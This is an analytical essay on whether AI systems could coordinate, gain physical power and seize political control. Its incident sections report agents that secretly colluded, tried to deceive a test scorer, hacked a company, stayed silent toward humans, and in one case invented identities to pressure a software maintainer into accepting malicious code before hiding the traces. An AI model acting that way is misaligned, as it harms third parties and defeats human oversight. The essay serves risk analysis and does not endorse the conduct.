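| Human-level AIs win by numbers | Spontaneous cooperation and a lasting common purpose, across many owners |

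The last row is by far the most demanding, because the AIs in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay have to wait for a chance to act together. Until then, the copies would have to keep their aim while their owners gave them new instructions and replaced old models with new ones. They would also have to recognise the right moment to act.

### What shared weights do and don't provide

People who plan a revolt have to guess whether their neighbours will join, and many stay at home for fear of acting alone. Identical copies of an AI may have less of this problem. If one copy would accept an offer to cooperate, another in the same situation probably would too, so each copy's own choice is good evidence of what the others will do. Copies can also exchange long notes in seconds, and may need fewer words than people do because they interpret a message the same way.

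Copies of an AI are rarely in the same situation. One may work for a bank and another for the bank's competitor, with different instructions and different records of past events. Having the same weights also doesn't guarantee having the same aim. Two copies of a chess program playing each other will both try to win. A goal such as "complete my task" refers to something different for each copy, so copies with that goal will help one another only when doing so serves their separate tasks. Copies with a goal such as "make as much steel as possible" would share an aim, because the goal refers to the world and not to each copy's own task. For this premise, which of these kinds of goal training produces may matter more than whether the copies have the same weights.

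Similarity can even prevent coordination when copies need to do different things. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examines this with the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is only worth visiting if it isn't too crowded. Suppose 100 agents share a server with room for 50, and each uses it with probability one half. If they decide independently, the number that turn up usually falls within about 5 of the average. If similar reasoning about the same past events gives each pair of decisions a correlation ρ, the typical deviation becomes

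√(100 × ½ × ½ × (1 + 99ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 16.5, so the server is often badly overloaded and often half empty. Agents that can talk could agree to take turns instead. In an uprising, the copies would have to both act at the same time and divide the targets between them.

Agents built on different models can fail to coordinate where copies of one model succeed. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents built on large language models (LLMs) can coordinate with a partner they have never met. In one game, an agent must tell its partner whether an animal is a cat or a dog. It can remove the wall between them for a guaranteed reward of 5, or signal with a light. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, which worked with copies of itself. But the choice of signal was arbitrary, so partners built on other models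 misread it, and mixed pairs scored well below 5. Most real agents can explain themselves in words, which makes arbitrary signals less of an obstacle.

### Experiments in which groups coordinate poorly

Any two agents may misunderstand each other or duplicate work, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. A hierarchy reduces the number of links (to 999 if one of the thousand agents coordinates the rest) but makes the group depend on its coordinator.

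Language-model agents have often coordinated badly, even when their task was to cooperate. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and models in a game where group members adjust their guesses to reach a target together and get feedback only on the combined result. Both did worse in larger groups, but the decline was often steeper for the models. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players who needed to adjust, and more people did this as groups grew. No AI agent did this, and the agents kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to the target.

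Agents that can talk to each other have other coordination problems. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of tests in which each agent exchanges messages with its neighbours in a network, some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed a strategy without telling anyone what it was. Agents usually believed what their neighbours told them, which helped except when a neighbour was wrong. They also did some things well, such as noticing conflicts between other agents and helping to resolve them.

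*CollabSim* (2026) describes ten agents that were supposed to make and trade shapes. As the deadline approached, one agent called the team "active but fragmented", and another stopped trading and made what it needed for itself. In a different game, the agents understood each other well but agreed to look after themselves instead of investing in the group, so good communication doesn't ensure a common aim.

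The practical gains from teams have been modest too. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that Cemri and colleagues tested seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did little better than a single agent. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways the teams failed, including unclear roles, lost information and stopping too soon, and found that rewording the instructions wasn't enough to fix them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that some such failures have a common cause. An agent with a poor model of what information its teammates have may fail to share something they need.

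These results are evidence against assuming that a large population of AIs would work together smoothly. They are weaker evidence about future systems, because several of the failures seem to come from a lack of skill that developers have strong commercial reasons to fix. They are also little evidence about spontaneous cooperation. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) notes that in four earlier studies, including work on unfamiliar partners, researchers had told the agents that a partner or group existed. It also cites research on secret collusion, in which agents hide messages inside innocent-looking text. Models from 2024 could do this only to a limited extent, but more capable models were better at it.

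### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents cooperated although no one had asked them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages for the others and improvised a message board. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

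*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to parts of its internal systems. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

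#### Why the agents joined

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a general way to deceive the automated scorer and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked.

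Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when recruitment was at its peak. The tools labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

The agents had separate tasks, but a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all. This shared interest explains much of their cooperation without any loyalty to AI as such, but some of their behavior went beyond it. Agents freely shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and the investigators noticed hardly any attempts to profit from others' work without contributing. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others information. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, but after others urged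 it on, it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational."

That agent believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it thought it had little left to lose. Another agent, which had invented one of these risky experiments, removed its own version shortly before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its task too great. The agents seem to have given some weight to the group's interests while still caring about their own tasks.

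#### How well they coordinated

The group was far better organised than most of the groups in the experiments. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages. They reached several milestones that the investigators think a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

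They also overwrote each other's work, and some crashed in their own experiments. One announced a risky step and allowed the others about 40 seconds to object. Their largest mistake was a shared belief, formed after reading a paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI had not switched on, and no copy corrected the others. They never found the general method they were looking for, and Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

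#### How far the incident generalises

OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, so it was more inclined to cooperate than an arbitrary AI would be. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging began when the model generalised from training with an official collaboration tool. Agents had also used improvised message boards in training since May, and training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. In preliminary tests, agents given OpenAI's normal product instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. That figure covers break-ins, not cooperation, but it suggests that the setting had a large effect.

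Developers will probably keep training models to collaborate, however, because customers want teams of agents. If that training also makes models cooperate when no one has assigned them to, such cooperation may continue. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

The evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents or may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say that any omission important to their conclusions is noted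 in the report.

#### Whether any agent would tell people

Copies of an AI conspiring against people would need to keep their plan secret as well as cooperate. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join for that reason. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But a search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

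If the agents' choices were independent, finding no reports in 1,300 transcripts would still be compatible with a reporting rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, a plot involving 10,000 copies would produce about 20 reports, and almost certainly at least one. But the copies share weights, so if they all lean towards silence, they may all stay silent. Shared weights could also help people, because a developer that trained one model to report such plots reliably would have trained every copy to do so. Giving agents an easy way to raise the alarm would also remove one of the reasons they gave for not doing so.

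#### Evidence for a lasting purpose

Neither report contains evidence that the agents had a common aim beyond the test. The agents reasoned at length about deceiving the automated scorer but very rarely about hiding from people. The investigators didn't study whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so the incident can't rule out such an aim in these models or their successors.

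It does show that work can outlast the agents that do it. The founder of the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. The agents didn't need a common purpose to do this, since a stolen key is useful to whoever finds it. But if an agent with its own aim left instructions as well as keys, later agents inclined to help their peers might follow the instructions without sharing or knowing that aim.

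## How AI could turn digital skill into physical power

Even a large population of AIs with a single aim would be programs running in buildings that people own, power and repair. Premise 6 is that AIs could nonetheless act in the physical world. They might get people to act for them, run existing firms and infrastructure, design technology for others to build, or direct robots. All of these depend at first on human cooperation, which somebody has a chance to refuse. Robots would remove that chance only once they could also build and maintain one another.

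### Paying people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people, argues that an agent gains all the physical abilities of whoever it hires, such as driving, moving objects and meeting people. The worker doesn't have to know what the job is for.

A marketplace for such work already exists. RentAHuman, which launched in 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, post tasks and pay for the results. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but sign-ups don't show how much work AI is handing out. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected public listings at the end of May and found 779 that offered a task. Almost all were on RentAHuman, and two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. Labels on the platforms attributed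 676 of the tasks to humans and only 72 to an agent or bot. About half of the 779 asked for physical action, and slightly more than half were already marked "cancelled".

According to the founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the service had 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, or four cents per user. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how a WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour and no agents contacted him. When he applied for jobs himself, one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for an AI start-up. He hesitated, and the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

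*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns against generalising from these early findings about one platform. JURIST points out that an agent that hires people usually works for a company or developer. It therefore mainly increases what its owner can do, and the owner can stop paying.

A low volume of hiring is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous plan might need few workers. The survey points out that a platform trying to block such plans would have to recognise dangerous combinations of tasks that look harmless individually. But people who do small jobs without knowing their purpose can do only part of what such a plan might require. A courier may deliver a sealed box for a stranger, but to hide a data centre from the police for two years, an AI would probably need people who knew at least part of the plan and wanted it to succeed.

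### Persuading people

AI is already better than skilled people at some kinds of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy question in writing with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the questions and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

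Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still did worse than it did. They matched it only when the experimenters made the AI write messages as short and slow as theirs. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under these limits, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Its advantage may therefore shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can say 300 words in a second, but the experiments didn't test speech.

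In another experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still larger than the human persuaders' effect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this.

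Giving a few pence to a children's charity also barely tests Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI seeking allies would have to persuade someone to risk prison or betray an employer, probably over months and despite objections from friends and colleagues.

#### The software maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AISI hacking exercise became an unplanned test of persuasion under more realistic conditions. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs, and AISI had given the agents open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found that in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

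In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

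AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed by permitted means. AISI also can't say how much the agent believed it was dealing with real people. As in the Hugging Face incident, the agent was trying to complete a test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it, and only narrowly.

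One refusal doesn't protect against an AI that can ask thousands of people. But each person it asks may also report it. Suppose each approach has a chance *p* of winning an ally and a chance *q* of exposing the plan, and that otherwise nothing happens. If the AI keeps asking until it either wins an ally or is exposed, its chance of winning the ally first is

p ÷ (p + q)

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, the AI has a 9% chance. If *q* is only 0.1%, it has a 91% chance. The ratio between these chances grows when a plan needs several allies. If it needs five, the chance is less than one in 100,000 in the first case and about 62% in the second. A more persuasive AI has a higher *p*, but it also needs a low *q*, which depends partly on how closely people monitor AI systems and how easily they can report a suspicious approach. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but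 the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days earlier.

#### Allies and property safe from shutdown

In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that human allies could help AIs avoid being switched off. Most servers are in a few areas, so people who realised that AIs had turned against them could greatly reduce the AIs' numbers by attacking or shutting down those areas. He therefore expects hostile AIs to seek at least one "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment once AIs were in charge. The allies would use the AIs' ideas to make money, rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the headquarters would officially belong to people, the authorities might struggle to detect the danger.

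AIs might also use a company's servers as a headquarters while appearing to work for the company. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could eventually become strong enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. He calls all these scenarios speculative and offers them as examples.

An AI headquarters might be easy to hide while it was small. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies of an AI on Karnofsky's figures. With cooling, the chip draws about a kilowatt, so each copy would need at least 100 watts or so, even with the chips in constant use. A thousand copies would use about 100 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings can supply. A million would use about 100 megawatts, as much as roughly 80,000 American homes. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population could fit into a small space, perhaps underground, but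 it would still need a large electricity supply and a way to remove the heat. More efficient AI would be easier to hide.

### Running firms and infrastructure

An AI that already manages a business has less need for secret allies, because staff and suppliers follow its instructions as part of their jobs. Karnofsky expects companies to give AI this authority because doing so is profitable, and thinks AIs may also come to operate large numbers of vehicles and robots.

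Small experiments show that AI can do some of this. Andon Labs, which sets up businesses run by AI agents, opened a café where the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers, according to Fortune (2026). At the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna chooses the products and prices, and has hired two full-time workers. Luna has also made mistakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

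In Anthropic's experiment with an AI-run office kiosk, the AI at first lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing, according to The Decoder. With newer models and better software, Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. But customers could still manipulate the AI, and it ran into legal difficulties.

None of these AIs owns the business it runs. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so it could replace Luna with a human manager and the shop could stay open. The owner of a power grid might find it much harder to replace an AI if the grid's experienced human operators had left ten years earlier. AI gains more power from running things as people lose the ability to take over again, which also follows from the argument about gradual handover.

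An AI could also hack into machines it hadn't been given control of, but shutting down infrastructure is easier than running it. Stopping a power station doesn't give a hacker the ability to replace a damaged turbine. An AI could therefore use hacking to do damage or make threats before it could use hacking to run an economy.

### Designing technology for others to build

An AI might instead invent something that people would build for their own reasons, such as a better battery or a new drug. The AI would gain little power from this unless it shared in the profits or kept some control over the product. Karnofsky gives the example of people manufacturing robots without knowing about a flaw that lets AIs take control of the robots later. He also expects AIs to develop weapons, but the people building those would have to be much more willing to help or much less likely to notice what they were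 making.

Someone still has to turn a design into a working object. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with this in a laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

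Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On four of the five individual tasks, more participants succeeded with AI than without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

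The trial shows that strong scores on written biology tests don't guarantee success in the lab. But it used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also measured how much AI helps novices working alone, whereas an AI with money could pay an experienced laboratory. The laboratory's staff would have more of the practical skill that the novices lacked, but they would also be more likely to recognise a dangerous order and report it.

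### Robots that build robots

Robots would let AI act in the physical world without asking people to do things for it. People still make, install and repair robots, but that could change if robots and automated factories became able to build more of themselves. Davidson and Rose Hadshar called this an "industrial explosion" in a 2025 article for Forethought. They expect it to have three stages, which Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

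| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous replicators | Robots and automated factories | Doubling about once a year at first, then faster |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Machines that build things atom by atom | Doubling in days or weeks |

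The central idea of the second stage is that growth doesn't require new inventions. If a factory and its robots can build a second factory and an identical set of robots in a year, the two factories can build two more the next year. Automated factories could keep copying themselves until they ran short of materials, energy or land, whereas software research depends on new ideas, which may get harder to find.

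Current robot production is far from this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number in use doubles in about eight years. Doubling it in one year would have required more than eight times as many new robots.

The world has about 3.5 billion workers and 4.7 million industrial robots, or roughly 750 workers per robot. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would match the number of workers in almost ten years. This would take about four and a half years if the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, and about ten weeks if each doubling took a week. Comparing numbers alone overstates what today's robots can do, because most of them repeat a narrow set of movements in a workplace designed around them. A robot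 that welds car doors, for example, can't mine copper or repair a substation.

Robots would also have to make nearly everything they and their factories need. If they could make 95% of the parts but people still had to make the motors' bearings, the number of robots could grow only as fast as people supplied bearings. A stockpile would only delay this limit. The estimates for the third stage are the most speculative, because nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. Living cells show that small machines can copy themselves quickly, but not that engineers could soon design one to build whatever they wanted.

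### What AI needs from people until then

Until machines can do all this work, AI will depend on people for chips, electricity, cooling and repairs. If 5% of existing chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after 13 years. But a data centre can fail much sooner for other reasons, such as a damaged transformer, a broken cooling pump or a power station that runs out of fuel. A site with solar panels and batteries might last longer, though it would probably support fewer copies of the AI.

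An AI that killed most people before automating this work would therefore probably soon destroy itself. That gives any AI with long-term aims a strong reason to wait, as the AI in *AI 2027* does. That reason wouldn't stop an AI that didn't care about surviving or that misjudged what it needed. Such an AI could still cause a catastrophe without gaining lasting power.

Dependence on human workers also doesn't prevent AI from ruling through them. Human rulers have always relied on farmers and engineers who could in principle have stopped working. An AI that controlled wages, or had the backing of a government, might keep the power stations staffed in the same way. That would depend on how well the workers could organise against it and who controlled the police and the army.

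Dependence also affects whether allies can trust the promises that Karnofsky imagines AIs making to them. While an AI needs its allies to maintain its servers, it has a reason to treat them well. It loses that reason once robots can do the job, and allies who foresee this may refuse to help automate their own work. An AI that valued keeping its promises could still be trustworthy, but its allies would have little way to check whether it held that value.

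Waiting is also risky for the AI. If the number of robots doubled only once a year, the AI's developer would probably replace it and many of its successors before there were enough robots to match the human workforce.

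## Whether control of economic resources becomes political and military power

Premise 7 is that control of enough of the economy brings political and military power. Whether this is true depends on the kind of control, because people can produce, manage or own wealth without being able to keep it from someone with an army. A robot workforce larger than the human one would still have owners, and those owners would still live under governments with police and armies.

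### Producing, managing, owning and defending wealth

The claim that AI can do most paid work covers producing wealth and much of managing it, but not owning or defending it. AI could do nearly all the work at a container port, including driving the cranes, planning the loading and setting the prices, while a pension fund owned the port and collected the profit. The fund couldn't defend the port itself. It would call the police if thieves broke in, and would have to hope that its government responded if a foreign navy blocked the harbour.

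States enforce ownership claims and can also cancel them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still owned the money but couldn't spend it, despite its large army and nuclear weapons, because other countries held the accounts. A factory or data centre is harder to take away from a distance, but its owner needs guards or a friendly government to keep it.

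Managers can have power without owning anything if nobody else can do their job, and *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on this kind of dependence. An AI manager's power would mainly be the ability to stop the work it manages. That can win large concessions, but a government willing to accept the damage from a stoppage could still cut off the electricity to the AI's computers.

### A company that acquired an army

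The East India Company is probably the best historical example of a business using its trade to gain territory. Elizabeth I granted it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters allowed it to raise troops and wage war. It lost a war against the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, but after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire broke up into competing states that were much weaker opponents.

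In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company, with about 3,000 men, defeated the far larger army of the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. The company had secretly agreed to put one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, on the throne, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Trade had paid for the small army that won this right, and the taxes paid for a much larger one. By the early nineteenth century the company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

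The company remained subject to the British state, however. When it needed a government loan in 1773, Parliament began supervising it. After a large part of its Indian army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred its territories and troops to the Crown. The company's soldiers were in India, but its directors and shareholders lived in Britain and could not resist an Act of Parliament.

### Owners whom rulers dispossessed

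The Knights Templar were a religious order of soldiers who owned estates across Europe and lent money to kings. In October 1307 Philip IV of France, who owed them money, arrested the Templars in his kingdom on charges of heresy, and the pope dissolved the order in 1312. Most of the order's fighting men were in Cyprus, and its French houses held mainly estate managers and older members.

Two similar orders survived for centuries. The Teutonic Knights ruled Prussia, and the Hospitallers, who later received most of the Templars' property, were conquering Rhodes when Philip ordered the arrests. Territory was probably not the only reason they survived, but it gave them a base that no king could close just by sending officers.

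Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003. He controlled the oil company Yukos and had funded opposition parties. The government demanded billions of dollars in unpaid taxes from Yukos and auctioned the company's main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion, but Russia refused to pay.

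Before the arrest, money had brought Russian businessmen a great deal of political influence. They helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996, when his government was unpopular and short of cash, and several of them acquired state companies very cheaply. By 2003 Vladimir Putin had firm control of the security services and no longer needed their help.

Bengal in 1757 and Russia in 1996 both had weak or divided rulers whom money could influence. Philip and the later Putin had loyal forces, could reach the assets they wanted, and could use them without the old owners, since other people could manage a Templar farm or a Yukos oil field. These cases were chosen to differ, so they can't show how often wealth becomes power, but they suggest which conditions to look for.

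An AI company today looks more like Yukos than the East India Company. Its data centres are large, can't be moved, and are mostly in countries with strong governments. This supports Christiano's view that a dominant firm would be more likely to have its property seized by force than to seize everyone else's. The comparison would weaken if officials couldn't operate the systems they confiscated, or if the systems kept obeying the company. A government that relied on the company's AI to run its police would be in an even weaker position.

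### How well wealth predicts victory in war

States already have armies and can tax their citizens, so for them the link between wealth and force is more direct, though still difficult to measure. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross domestic product (GDP) and population exaggerate the power of large, poor countries, which use most of what they produce to feed, police and administer their own people. He would instead measure net resources, what remains after subtracting these costs.

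Nobody has complete records of these costs for the past two centuries, so Beckley uses a simple substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was almost twice the size of Britain's in 1870, but that Britain's output per person was about six times China's. Beckley's measure therefore rates Britain about three times as strong as China, whereas GDP alone would rank China as the stronger country.

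Beckley tested the measure on long rivalries between great powers and on wars and lesser disputes since the early nineteenth century. It identified the winners modestly more often than GDP or a standard index that combines population, industry and military strength, but each measure was still wrong about a substantial minority of conflicts. Even the British example fits imperfectly, because by Maddison's estimates Britain and China were about equal on Beckley's measure in 1850, eight years after Britain had won the First Opium War.

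The Wilson Quarterly (2010) describes Beckley's earlier work on why rich countries fight better. Money spent on an army buys little without technology, infrastructure and educated leaders. Democracy and Western culture no longer explained who was stronger once he controlled for GDP per person, and democracy seemed to make countries weaker. The obvious exception is Vietnam, where the United States lost to a far poorer opponent. Beckley suggests the case was unusual, but it also illustrates a general difficulty. The United States could leave Vietnam and remain secure, so its opponents only had to outlast its willingness to fight.

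AI could supply much of the technology and skill that Beckley finds important. If it raised a country's output tenfold while the population stayed the same, his measure would rise a hundredfold. An increase that large is far outside the range of his data, and the costs of running AI workers, such as chips and electricity, would have to be subtracted from net resources.

His results also concern one state fighting another, so they are little evidence about a company that defies its own government. And winning a war is much easier than ruling the world. A country could win every war it fought and still avoid fighting some countries, especially those with nuclear weapons.

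### The barrier of nuclear weapons

A state with nuclear weapons can deter a stronger one if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. For example, Katzke and Futerman say the United States might eventually win a war with China, but wouldn't start one if it expected to lose even one major city. They therefore argue that AI would bring a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence could do this, to show that a race to build it would be dangerous even on the assumptions of people who favour one.

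*Superintelligence Strategy* explains how AI might let a state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. AI could make the ocean "transparent" by finding submarines from faint traces in sensor data. It could also locate mobile missile launchers on land, or guide a defence that shot down any missiles that survived an attack. The paper calls the result a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state uses cyberweapons or advanced drones to subdue its rivals but leaves their nuclear deterrents intact. Subnuclear dominance could bring enormous influence, since few governments would risk nuclear war over a trade dispute or a distant ally, but it would not bring world domination, because a nuclear-armed state could still retaliate if someone tried to conquer it.

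Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Others doubt that AI would let an attacker find and destroy a rival's forces. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, points out that AI can also help a defender deceive enemy sensors, so better detection does not guarantee victory. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that an attacker would need to be extraordinarily confident of destroying a rival's forces, and that the rival could respond with decoys, jamming and more missiles.

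Some arithmetic shows why the required confidence is so high. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles, and an attacker has an independent chance of destroying each one before launch.

| Attacker's capability | Chance that at least one missile gets through |
|---|---|
| Destroys each missile with 99% probability | 87% |
| Destroys each missile with 99.9% probability | 18% |
| Destroys each with 99% probability and intercepts each survivor with 99% probability | 2% |

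The last figure, which looks low enough to tempt a reckless attacker, is correct only if the failures are independent. A 5% chance that the tracking system failed completely, leaving the victim able to launch all 200 missiles, would raise the overall risk to about 6%. The attacker also couldn't test the whole system beforehand without starting the war. Superintelligent AI might make better simulations, but they would still depend on what it knew about its enemy's secret preparations.

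The strategic claim therefore needs either a reliable way around nuclear deterrence or an actor willing to accept a serious risk of retaliation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard turning an American lead in AI into a decisive advantage as an unsolved problem. They list it among the difficult challenges for a national AI project and ask how it might be done, even though they work at MIRI, whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction by default.

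#### Stopping the project before it succeeds

Rivals also have a reason to act before the technology is ready. Katzke and Futerman think a state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited. The United States seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

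*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already close to a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each holds back because the others would sabotage any attempt at domination. Data centres are large and vulnerable, and a cyberattack could ruin a training run without killing anyone. But deterrence works only if states notice a dangerous project in time. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be good enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's work. Deterrence might also fail if training came to need far fewer chips, or if the decisive progress happened within weeks.

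Deterrence would work differently against AI acting for itself. An AI has no cities or citizens to lose, although it would need power stations and data centres until it could replace them. A state might also struggle to carry out a threat to destroy these if they were on its own territory. Nuclear weapons protect a state from foreign armies, but do little against someone who takes over its government and gains control of the weapons.

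### Taking over a state from inside

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

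They are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A head of state might order the army to adopt AI that obeyed only him. The leader of an AI company might make its systems secretly loyal to someone outside the military chain of command, and those systems would build the same loyalty into their successors, including the ones the armed forces eventually used. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup that nobody else could anticipate. A coup may need only part of the army. Some have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

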